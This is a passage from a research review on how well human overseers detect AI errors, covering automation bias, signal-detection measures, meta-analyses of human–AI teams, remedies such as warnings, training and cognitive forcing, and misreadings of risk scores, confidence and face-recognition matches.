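Accuracy rose by about five percentage points from the first row to the last because people accepted more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong, and the AI was usually right. The differences in d′ are too small to distinguish from chance, so the rise in accuracy doesn't show that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. With an AI less accurate than its users, the same change in behaviour would probably have reduced accuracy.

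The displays probably failed to improve error detection because they gave people more information about the AI but hardly any about the car. To tell right advice from wrong, an overseer needs evidence that tends to differ between the two, such as a fault visible in a photograph or the price of a similar car. The separate assessments could not provide such evidence because the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed.

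The two assessments came from the same model, GPT-5.1, so they could easily share a mistake, but participants still took agreement between them as confirmation. When the assessments agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 71% to 80% but cut the share of errors people caught from 37.5% to 25%. When the assessments disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing.

This is good evidence that people can be persuaded by a worthless cue, but it isn't evidence that they would ignore a useful one. If a system's internal disagreements did predict errors, people might learn to look out for them, particularly if they found out afterwards which verdicts had been right, which Mishra's participants never did.

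### The average over hundreds of experiments

The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from this meta-analysis in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%.

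According to the summary of the results in *Confirmation bias* (2025), combinations of people and AI usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, and better than either alone when the people were better than the AI. Combining them also reduced accuracy in decision tasks but improved results when they created content. In studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, there was no overall effect.

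Most of these experiments used kinds of AI that are now outdated. In October 2026 the same researchers published a synthesis of experiments with generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). They had AI agents find and read the studies, which produced 1,955 results from 420 papers. They measured differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, compared with 0.64 in the 2024 analysis. They did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35, compared with 0.23 in 2024.

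The second figure is based on only 171 results, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. Results also varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Still, two sets of studies with almost no overlap found results in the same direction.

A person working with an AI can do worse than the better of the two alone, even when the person can detect errors. The car buyers had a d′ above zero and still scored 11 points below their AI. The loss may also come from rejecting right answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so most of those doctors would have gained more from recognising its good answers than from catching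 its bad ones.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 conclusion was too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. They reanalyzed the same 370 results, which by their count came from 74 studies. Only ten of those studies told participants the right answer after each case. In these ten, human–AI combinations did slightly better than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = 0.12), while in the others they did worse (g = −0.17). The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers.

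Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study in the set compared people who received feedback with similar people who did not. The doctors who misjudged the invented drug did so despite getting feedback on every patient, but they saw only whether the patient recovered, which is a much noisier signal than being told whether the AI was right. Berger and colleagues themselves warn that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning, and it is the only kind many overseers get.

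### How far the experiments resemble real work

Defenders of oversight can object that almost all of this evidence comes from artificial tasks. *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* (Raees, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews recent studies and concludes that researchers have largely neglected realistic decisions. The doctors who classified heart sounds could not examine a patient or order another test. Adam Hart rejected the fluids because he saw a catheter, the kind of information such experiments remove.

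This seems to be the strongest part of the objection. If overseers are valuable mainly because they know things the system doesn't, an experiment in which both have the same information will underestimate them. But this point applies only to jobs in which overseers have more information than the system. A clerk who sees the same form as the AI, or a screener who sees the same X-ray, is in much the same position as the experiment's participants.

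A second complaint is that the AI in these experiments is wrong too often. Sánchez makes this point about the 2023 mammography experiment, where 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than in clinical use. The suggestions were also made up, and no patient depended on the answers. Sánchez therefore treats the result as proof that wrong advice can sway radiologists, but not as an estimate of how often it does so in a clinic.

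A high error rate in the laboratory certainly exaggerates the total damage from over-reliance. If the very experienced radiologists had kept the same habits with a system that was right 95% of the time, they would have made about three mistakes per hundred mammograms when its suggestion was wrong and about 17 when it was right, so under-reliance would have been a much larger problem. But the share of errors that people miss may well be higher at work than in the laboratory, because errors are rarer at work and rare errors are harder to catch.

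The mix of cases in a test also affects how people judge them. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave radiologists old screening mammograms, half of which showed cancer. Without AI, they found 81% of the cancers, compared with 61% when radiologists had first read the same images in ordinary screening. They also raised false alarms for a third of the healthy women. Radiologists who expect to find cancer evidently use a different standard, so an experimenter who fills a test with cancers will change the behaviour under study.

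Results from lay participants are still relevant to specialists. The doctors in the drug experiments repeated a mistake that anonymous internet users had made in an earlier version, and the radiologists and pathologists all followed some wrong outputs. But expertise reduced over-reliance in three of the medical experiments, so figures from lay people, such as the car buyers' 61%, should not be applied to specialists.

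In a Swedish breast screening trial that Sánchez reviews, more than 105,000 women received either AI-supported reading or the standard reading by two radiologists. The AI group had 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was the same. Radiologists also had 44% fewer images to read with AI support. This is good evidence that AI improves screening. However, the researchers did not report how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes or how the AI would have done alone, so the trial does not show how well radiologists detect its errors.

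Evidence from American hospitals is less encouraging. Hundreds of them used an AI system that warns of sepsis before anyone tested it independently. Researchers then tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Individual doctors and nurses may have correctly dismissed many of those alerts, but they saw them one patient at a time, and no one had recognised how poorly the system performed overall. This is a real counterpart to the failing heart-sound system, although the sepsis system may have been poor from the start.

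The conditions in which a system is used can also drift from those it was built for. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography system at 12 British screening sites. The images differed enough from earlier ones that the developers had to adjust the threshold for raising an alarm. Statistics on thousands of cases can reveal such a change long before an individual reader would notice it.

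### What to measure at work

To find out whether overseers can tell right outputs from wrong ones, an organisation would have to record the AI's output, the overseer's final decision and the correct answer for a random sample of ordinary cases. It would need to establish the correct answer the same way for accepted and rejected outputs, for example by having specialists review each file without knowing what the AI or the overseer had said. Checking only disputed cases would miss the errors that the overseer accepted and nobody disputed.

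The organisation could use these records to calculate the two reliance rates, and from them d′. It could also withhold the AI's output in some randomly chosen cases to measure how accurate overseers are alone. This avoids asking them to write down an answer before they see the output, which may change how they respond to it. To learn what the AI adds, the organisation could then compare the accuracy of the person, the AI, and the two together in the same workplace.

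Measuring over-reliance in breast screening would take a large study. The Swedish trial found about eight cancers per 1,000 women, including those that appeared between screenings. If an AI alone missed a fifth of them, it would miss 1.6 per 1,000. Measuring an over-reliance rate to within ten percentage points requires 96 missed cancers, and therefore about 60,000 women, slightly more than the trial's AI group. This is feasible for a national screening programme but not for a single hospital. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a Scottish study, shows that clinics can collect part of this information during normal work. Among 10,889 women, routine screening found 106 cancers, and AI support led to the diagnosis of another 11.

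Other fields have more errors to study, but it is harder to tell which outputs were wrong. A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, unless it lends to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse.

The results could differ between jobs. If the person and the AI together outperformed the AI alone, the AI Act's reliance on trained overseers would be justified for that job. If d′ were close to zero, overseers could barely tell right outputs from wrong ones, so the human check would add almost nothing and the organisation would have to improve the system or its safeguards. If overseers could detect errors but still lowered accuracy by rejecting right outputs, warning them to be more sceptical would make their decisions worse.

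## Do warnings, training and changed procedures help?

A remedy for over-reliance may help people tell wrong outputs from right ones, which raises d′, or it may only make them accept fewer outputs, right or wrong, which raises the criterion, c. Researchers can separate the two effects only if they record what people did with right outputs as well as wrong ones.

### Warnings on chatbot answers

The simplest remedy is a sentence telling people that the AI may be wrong. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely*, compared such a disclaimer with two other remedies in an experiment with 400 online workers. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers arranged for the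 advice on the logic questions to be right half the time.

One group saw plain advice, and a second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw the advice with coloured highlighting on the words the model had generated with the least confidence. The fourth saw an "implicit answer", which gave the reasoning but left people to work out the conclusion. The table covers the logic questions on which the advice differed from a person's first answer. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

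| What people saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Highlighting mainly made people more reluctant to follow advice, whether right or wrong, but people who saw the disclaimer followed wrong advice less often and right advice slightly more often. This is a little surprising because the same disclaimer appeared under every answer, so people could not use it to identify the wrong ones. If it worked, it must have made people think harder about questions they could partly solve themselves.

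The disclaimer may not have worked at all. Bo and colleagues judged each remedy by how much more often people followed right advice than wrong advice. The disclaimer improved this measure on one task, with a p-value of 0.04, but they made twelve such comparisons across the two tasks, so one result at that level could easily be luck. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the measure on the jar task, and the groups did not differ significantly in final accuracy on either task.

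In the jars experiment, the implicit answer reduced one type of error but increased another. If any movement towards the advice counts as following it, the share of bad advice that people followed fell from 85% to 57%, but the share of good advice they followed also fell, from 91% to 67%, and d′ stayed at about 0.3. The results for bad advice alone would have made the change look like a success.

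A disclaimer that works at first may not keep working. The typical participant finished in under ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message they see under every answer. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed such experiments in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment they cite, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by particular false claims it had produced.

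More specific information looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people in three fields check for errors and rely on it more appropriately. A clerk who knows that a system misreads handwritten dates, and not just that it makes mistakes, can check the dates. This evidence supports the AI Act's requirement that overseers understand a system's limitations more than its requirement that they stay aware of automation bias.

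### Training

People can also learn about failures by experiencing them. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some trainees were only told that the aid could fail, while others saw it fail during training. Those who had seen it fail later checked more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis.

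The experiment was too small to show whether this extra checking led people to accept fewer wrong diagnoses. Still, checking is a better sign than general distrust, because someone who checks can confirm a right output as well as reject a wrong one. Trainees might give up on the system altogether, as many of Dietvorst's participants did. But those participants had to choose between the model's judgment and their own for a whole set of cases, whereas Bahner's trainees could check each diagnosis.

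Courses on AI seem to give less protection against automation bias than their organisers might hope. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They then diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors got sound recommendations throughout, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted the AI.

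Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning, after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76% of cases, compared with 91% in the other group. If the errors did not lower scores in the three cases with correct recommendations, the adjusted loss averaged about 28 points in the cases with flawed ones.

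The course did not make doctors immune to planted errors, but it may still have helped, because the trial included no untrained doctors for comparison. The gap between the groups also overstates how much the errors misled doctors, because those who rejected a bad recommendation still had to find the diagnosis alone, while doctors in the other group had been given it. A third group working without AI would have shown how much of the gap came from being misled.

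In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained doctors evaluated six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

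That average covers both sound and flawed recommendations, so some of the gain may have come from doctors accepting more good advice. Unlike a warning, the traffic light changes from case to case, so it can provide evidence about which outputs are wrong. It may work less well outside a trial, because other models can probably detect an error that a researcher has inserted more easily than one they would have made themselves.

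Doctors have also tried general courses on errors in thinking, with mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who learned about such errors made fewer mistakes on written cases designed to provoke those errors. In another study, training medical students to interrupt their snap judgements did not reduce their diagnostic errors. Recognising an error in thinking is presumably easier in a case written to provoke it than in ordinary work.

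### Why knowing about a bias need not reveal it

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and an overseer accepts 60% of its wrong outputs and rejects 10% of its right ones. In a hundred cases, the overseer accepts 81 right outputs and six wrong ones. If a trainer shares these figures, the overseer learns that about one in fifteen accepted outputs is wrong, but not which ones. If the overseer then rejects a random tenth of the outputs they would have accepted, they lose about eight right outputs and catch 0.6 wrong ones on average.

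To do better, the overseer would have to notice the bias in a particular case, which can be hard because deferring to the system may feel the same as agreeing with it. For example, an AI's diagnosis of pneumonia can lead a doctor to look for signs of pneumonia and find some. The signs are real, so the doctor can give honest reasons for agreeing and may never wonder whether they would have noticed the same signs without the suggestion.

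People's confidence also isn't a reliable sign of whether they were right to follow or reject the AI's advice. On the logic questions in Bo and colleagues' experiment, confidence rose more after wrong choices than after right ones.

Professionals who know about bias often think it mainly affects other people, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. *ignorance is not always bliss*, a survey of Dutch psychologists and psychiatrists who assess offenders, describes earlier surveys in which such evaluators worried about bias in their field but often doubted that it affected their own work. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) discusses the related mistake of believing that only incompetent or unethical experts are biased, and argues that self-awareness cannot correct bias without structured, external measures.

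An outsider can compare an overseer's decisions with and without the AI's output to see how the output affects those decisions. The overseer can't see this effect directly but could learn about it from feedback.

### Accountability, incentives and feedback

Some overseers could detect more errors if they had a reason to try. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with students on a flight simulation. Students who knew they would have to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. But the airline pilots Mosier studied did no better when researchers held them accountable.

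What people are held accountable for probably affects how carefully they check a system's output. An employer who judges loan officers by how many files they close gives them a reason not to check. Fear of blame can also lead people to defer to the system, as Albright suggested about bail judges. An overseer who expects to be blamed only after overruling the system will tend to accept its mistakes.

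*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the most informative recent test. It defines "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny, in contrast to using a calculator for one step of a problem, where the person is still in charge of the reasoning. Participants answered seven trick questions, each with a tempting wrong answer that people can avoid by thinking carefully.

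In the first experiment, 359 people answered the questions in a laboratory, and about two thirds could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random. People with access consulted it about half of the time. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without access got 46% of the questions right. People with access got 71% right when the chatbot's answer was right and 32% when it was wrong. They were also more confident than people without access (77 compared with 65 on a 100-point scale), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

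The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Many people would have given the tempting answer anyway, and the figure includes those who consulted the chatbot first. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm. Since only about half of the participants consulted the chatbot on each question, the fall among those who did was probably closer to 27 percentage points.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of their 450 online participants 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. The others got no bonus or feedback. The first two rows of the table, from which d′ is calculated, include only questions on which people consulted the chatbot.

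| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong advice followed | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| d′ | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| Accuracy without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

These participants got better at telling right advice from wrong. They rejected more than twice as many wrong answers and also accepted slightly more right ones, so they were not just more cautious.

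The people given the bonus and feedback also became much better at answering the questions without AI. Someone who has solved a problem can recognise a wrong answer to it, so the bonus and feedback may have improved their reasoning in general rather than their attitude to AI. Wrong advice still lowered their accuracy by 19 points compared with working alone, against 12 points for the other group. The chatbot was wrong half of the time, and on average it didn't help them, as they got 63% right with it and 64% without it.

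Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, so it is unclear whether one or both helped. This matters to employers because they can offer a bonus more easily than immediate feedback. A hospital, for example, may not learn for months whether a diagnosis was right. It could, however, mix old cases with known answers into the staff's work and tell them how they did. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to check whether screeners spot them.

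### Answering first and waiting

Cognitive forcing makes people stop and think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 online participants. In the first, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. The comparison groups saw the suggestion at once, with an explanation.

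Participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrate in a photograph of a meal and replace it with one similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI found the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. When it picked the wrong one, people in the comparison groups followed it 64% of the time and people in the forcing groups 48%. In those meals, the comparison groups found the right ingredient 8% of the time and the forcing groups 27%. People without any AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered about half of the accuracy lost when the AI was wrong. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly, so the result can't be credited specifically to having people make their own judgement first.

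Yet accuracy over all the meals was almost identical, at 56% in the comparison groups and 57% in the forcing groups. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, so accuracy on the other three quarters must have fallen from about 72% to 67%. People rejected correct suggestions more often, which offset most of their gain on the meals the AI got wrong. On these figures, their ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones (d′) rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, but they also became more reluctant to accept any suggestion.

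Whether such a procedure is worthwhile depends on how accurate the AI is. If people kept the same habits with a better system, forcing would lower accuracy once the system was right more than about 80% of the time, a rough estimate based on rounded averages. Many systems in use are more accurate than that. A hospital might still want the procedure if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

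Forcing also takes more effort. Participants rated these designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. They liked and trusted the designs slightly less on average, but those differences were not significant. However, the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when its suggestion was wrong, so an organisation that chooses the most popular interface may get the one in which staff miss the most errors.

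Buçinca and colleagues also asked participants how much they enjoyed effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoyed it more gained more from forcing. Their success rate at the whole task, finding both the ingredient and its best replacement, rose from 2% to 11%, while the others' rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient.

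Later attempts have often failed to reproduce the benefit. In Schlicker's study, recording a judgement first didn't help doctors and medical students who were using a failing heart-sound system. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on psychiatric assessments of violence risk. Three forcing procedures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who didn't enjoy effortful thinking.

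Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, had people write their own response before seeing the AI's. The AI's false statements still lowered the quality of their work. People also relied more on the AI once they no longer had to write first, perhaps because they found the extra step tiring. The paper recommends reserving steps that force people to think for cases where the AI is not highly confident.

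Reviewers disagree about what this record means. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that improve appropriate reliance, while *Who Does What* notes that some researchers have found it can make automation bias worse. One explanation is that answering first gives people their own answer to compare with the AI's, but they still have to decide which is right when the two differ. People who are good at the task and know it can use their first answer as evidence, but those who doubt themselves may abandon it.

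Changing the order of information has a similar weakness. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* recommends that experts examine the most relevant evidence before they see anything that might bias them. But *Bias is persistent* tested a version of this idea in criminal risk assessment and found that seeing the relevant information first did not protect people from bias. Biasing information can still change a decision if people see it before the decision is final.

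Extra time may not be enough either. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, a 30-second limit per question cut accuracy without AI from 47% to 33%. But there was no reliable sign that people with unlimited time were better at choosing which of the chatbot's answers to follow.

### Help timed to the overseer's trust

Interrupting everyone on every case wastes effort on people who were already judging the output carefully. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried to intervene only when someone trusted the AI too much or too little. For each of 30 consecutive problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, made a final decision, learned the right answer and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Lay people answered science questions (30 people per group), and doctors diagnosed written cases (20 per group).

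Doctors' trust predicted both kinds of mistake. They accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, the AI gave an explanation supporting its answer when a person's trust fell below 5, and reasons its answer might be wrong when trust rose above 8. They added the over-reliance and under-reliance rates and called the sum "total inappropriate reliance". This measure suits the question here because people who accept right and wrong outputs equally often always score 100%, however cautious they are. Supporting explanations reduced the total by 9–38% when trust was low, depending on the task, and reasons for doubt reduced it by 19–36% when trust was high. The often-quoted reduction of "up to 38%" is therefore the best result from one setting,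 and it covers only moments of low trust when the person and the AI initially disagreed.

A test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, produced a similar improvement. When trust was very low or very high, the adaptive version reduced total inappropriate reliance from 83.5% to 68.2%. This means the gap between how often people accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice grew from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points. Their accuracy rose from 58% to 68%.

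The timing of explanations seems to have mattered, since giving the same explanations on every problem helped less and sometimes made decisions worse. Making people wait ten seconds before a final decision reduced over-reliance when their trust was high, but showing a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not reduce under-reliance when their trust was low.

The experiments were small. The comparisons at moments of high or low trust are also imperfect because the interventions could change how much people trusted the AI later on. The people with low trust in one group may therefore have differed from those with low trust in another. Comparing results across all the problems avoids this flaw, but the improvements were generally smaller.

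Using the method at work would also be difficult. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead of asking them, but their estimates were poor at identifying moments of high or low trust. Their participants learned the right answer after every problem, which few overseers do. High trust is sometimes justified. If a system is much more accurate than the person checking it, giving that person reasons to doubt every answer could do more harm than good.

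### A trial that would settle the matter

A decisive trial would recruit people who already check AI outputs for a living, in a field where someone can establish the right answers. Insurance clerks who check data that software has extracted from claims would suit, because a second team could compare the data with the original documents. The researchers would randomly assign clerks to work as usual or to receive one remedy: a general warning, training with real AI failures, a requirement to judge each case before seeing the AI's output, or regular feedback on cases with known answers. Each clerk would also do some randomly chosen cases without the AI.

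The trial would need more right outputs than wrong ones. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time, and clerks accept 60% of its wrong outputs and reject 5% of its right ones. If a remedy cut their acceptance of wrong outputs from 60% to 45%, they would catch 0.75 more errors per hundred cases. But if they also began to reject 5.8% of right outputs instead of 5%, the number of additional right outputs they rejected would be about the same as the number of additional errors they caught.

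The researchers would need about 170 wrong outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in over-reliance, and about 9,400 right outputs to rule out the small rise in under-reliance with similar reliability. Fifty clerks with 200 cases each would provide enough of both if their decisions were all independent, but one clerk's decisions tend to resemble each other, so the study would have to be larger. Almost none of the experiments on these remedies has come close to that size, so a remedy could have increased under-reliance enough to cancel out its benefit without anyone noticing.

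The trial should last at least six months, to see whether clerks start to ignore the warning or tire of answering first. In the final month, the researchers could remove the remedies and check whether clerks relied on the software more than before, as Ashktorab's participants did. If a warning made clerks accept fewer outputs, both right and wrong, but left d′ unchanged, an employer could get the same effect by telling clerks to reject more. If feedback raised d′ and the gain lasted, the employer would have good reason to pay for a steady supply of cases with known answers.

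## Do overseers read scores, confidence and explanations correctly?

An overseer with enough time, training and motivation can still misunderstand an output. A careful nurse may mistake an alert for a diagnosis, and a careful police officer may mistake a resemblance for an identification. The AI Act lists correct interpretation separately from awareness of automation bias. What correct interpretation requires depends on the kind of output.

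| Output | What it means | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Category, such as "high risk" | The case fell on one side of a cut-off that someone chose | All cases in the category are alike |
| Risk score, such as 20% | About 20 in 100 similar cases have the outcome, if the system is calibrated | A bad outcome proves that the score was wrong |
| Ranking | The order of the cases in this particular pool | The case in first place is a good one |
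| Similarity match | Two items look alike by the system's measure | The score is the chance that they are the same |
| Stated confidence | The system's estimate of its chance of being right | The system is right that often |
| Explanation | Reasons that support the output | A record of how the system reached the output |
| Fluent answer | Text in a style the model uses for right and wrong answers alike | The writer knows the subject |

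Suppose a lender labels applicants "high risk" if they score above 50. Applicants with scores of 49 and 51 get different labels although their scores are almost the same, while applicants with 51 and 99 get the same label. A ranking can also exaggerate small differences, and it hides how good the whole pool is, because the best of ten weak job applicants still comes first. An overseer who can see the underlying scores can avoid these mistakes.

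### Why most alerts may be false

Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients. An AI system flags 90% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of those who don't (its specificity). Out of 10,000 patients, 100 have the disease, and the system flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 healthy patients, which adds 495 false alarms. Only 90 of the 585 flagged patients, or about 15%, have the disease. In general,

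share of flags that are real = (prevalence × sensitivity) / [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

People who overlook this tend to confuse how often the system flags ill patients (90%) with how often flagged patients are ill (15%). An overall accuracy figure can add to the confusion. This system classifies 95% of patients correctly, but nearly all of those are healthy people it has cleared. The system is right 15% of the time when it flags someone and 99.9% of the time when it doesn't.

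A flag from this system multiplies the odds of disease by 18, which is the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate (0.90/0.05). Odds of 1:99 become 18:99, which is the 15% chance given above. If a nurse knows that the patient comes from a group in which 10% have the disease, the odds rise from 1:9 to 18:9, and the same flag means a 67% chance. Overseers therefore need to know how common the condition is among the patients they see. They should adjust for a symptom only if the system has not already taken it into account. Otherwise they will count the same evidence twice, as the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did.

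Whether the overseer should reject most of these flags depends on what they are for. Treating all 585 patients would mean treating 495 healthy people, but giving all 585 a cheap second test might be sensible. An instruction such as "confirm before treating" would be more useful here than the word "positive".

### A face match that police treated as an identification

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home for a theft he had not committed, as Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times that June. Someone had stolen watches from a shop in 2018, and the Michigan State Police compared a still from the shop's security video with about 49 million photographs. The search produced Williams's driving licence photo. The report sent to the Detroit police stated that the match was an investigative lead and not a positive identification.

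Detectives put the photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person. She picked Williams, and police arrested him and held him for about 30 hours. When Williams held the image from the video next to his face, he was obviously not the man in it.

The match meant that the software had rated two photographs as similar. It did not give the probability that they showed the same man, which also depends on how many photographs the software searched. A false match rate of one in 100,000 may be low enough for unlocking a phone, where the software compares one face with one stored face, but a search through 49 million photographs at that rate would produce about 490 false matches. Even if the thief's photo were in the collection and the software found it, only one of about 491 matches would be right. The most similar photo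 is more likely than the others to show the thief, but if he isn't in the collection, it will show someone innocent.

The line-up seemed to confirm the match but added little evidence. The software had already picked Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so a person who had watched the same video unsurprisingly chose him over five others. To check the match, detectives needed evidence that didn't depend on his appearance, such as where he was at the time of the theft. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face recognition result alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

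The officers had received a correct written statement of what the result meant, but it didn't help Williams. This is a reason to doubt that definitions in a user manual are enough.

### When stated confidence can be trusted

A system is calibrated if 90% of the outputs it gives with 90% confidence are right, and the same holds at other confidence levels. The table shows how many outputs are right for two imaginary systems that each give 100 outputs at each of three confidence levels.

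| Stated confidence | Right outputs, calibrated system | Right outputs, overconfident system |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| 75% | 75 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| 90% | 90 of 100 | 75 of 100 |

Researchers often summarise such a table with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of outputs at each level. This error is zero for the first system and 15 percentage points for the second. An overseer who knew about the second system's error could correct for it by subtracting 15 points from every confidence figure.

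A calibrated system can still give useless confidence figures. If a system is right 75% of the time and attaches 75% confidence to every output, it is perfectly calibrated, but the figures don't help the overseer decide which outputs to reject. To be useful for that, the figures must tend to be higher for right outputs than for wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The calibrated system in the table scores 0.68.

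Overseers also have to compare the system's confidence with their own accuracy. Suppose an overseer is right in 75% of yes-or-no cases and makes mistakes independently of a calibrated system. When the two disagree, the system is right a third of the time if its confidence is 60%, and three quarters of the time if its confidence is 90%. This overseer should side with the system only when its confidence is above 75%, but people who misjudge their own ability will use the wrong threshold. In an experiment reported in *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people who had received help calibrating their self-confidence more often followed whichever was more confident, the AI or themselves. Their final accuracy did not improve significantly, possibly because the help had also improved their first answers.

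Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when confidence is misleading. They had 184 people answer 20 logic puzzles, see advice from a simulated AI, and answer again. The advice came with a label of high, medium or low confidence and was right for ten puzzles. For eight puzzles, right answers were labelled high confidence and wrong ones low. For seven others, the labels were reversed. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the first group but by only two on the second.

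People who started with a wrong answer usually corrected it when right advice came with high confidence, but usually stayed wrong when the same kind of advice came with low confidence. Wrong advice with high confidence misled some people who had started with the right answer, but most of them kept it. A system that understates its accuracy can therefore cause under-reliance, so developers should not assume that understating confidence is safe.

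The labels in this experiment were an extreme case, because the high and low labels were right in only eight of 15 puzzles, barely better than chance, and participants had no way of knowing which to believe. The results show that people follow confidence labels, but they don't show whether people could learn to ignore bad ones. Each puzzle also had the same label for every participant, so differences in puzzle difficulty may explain part of the result.

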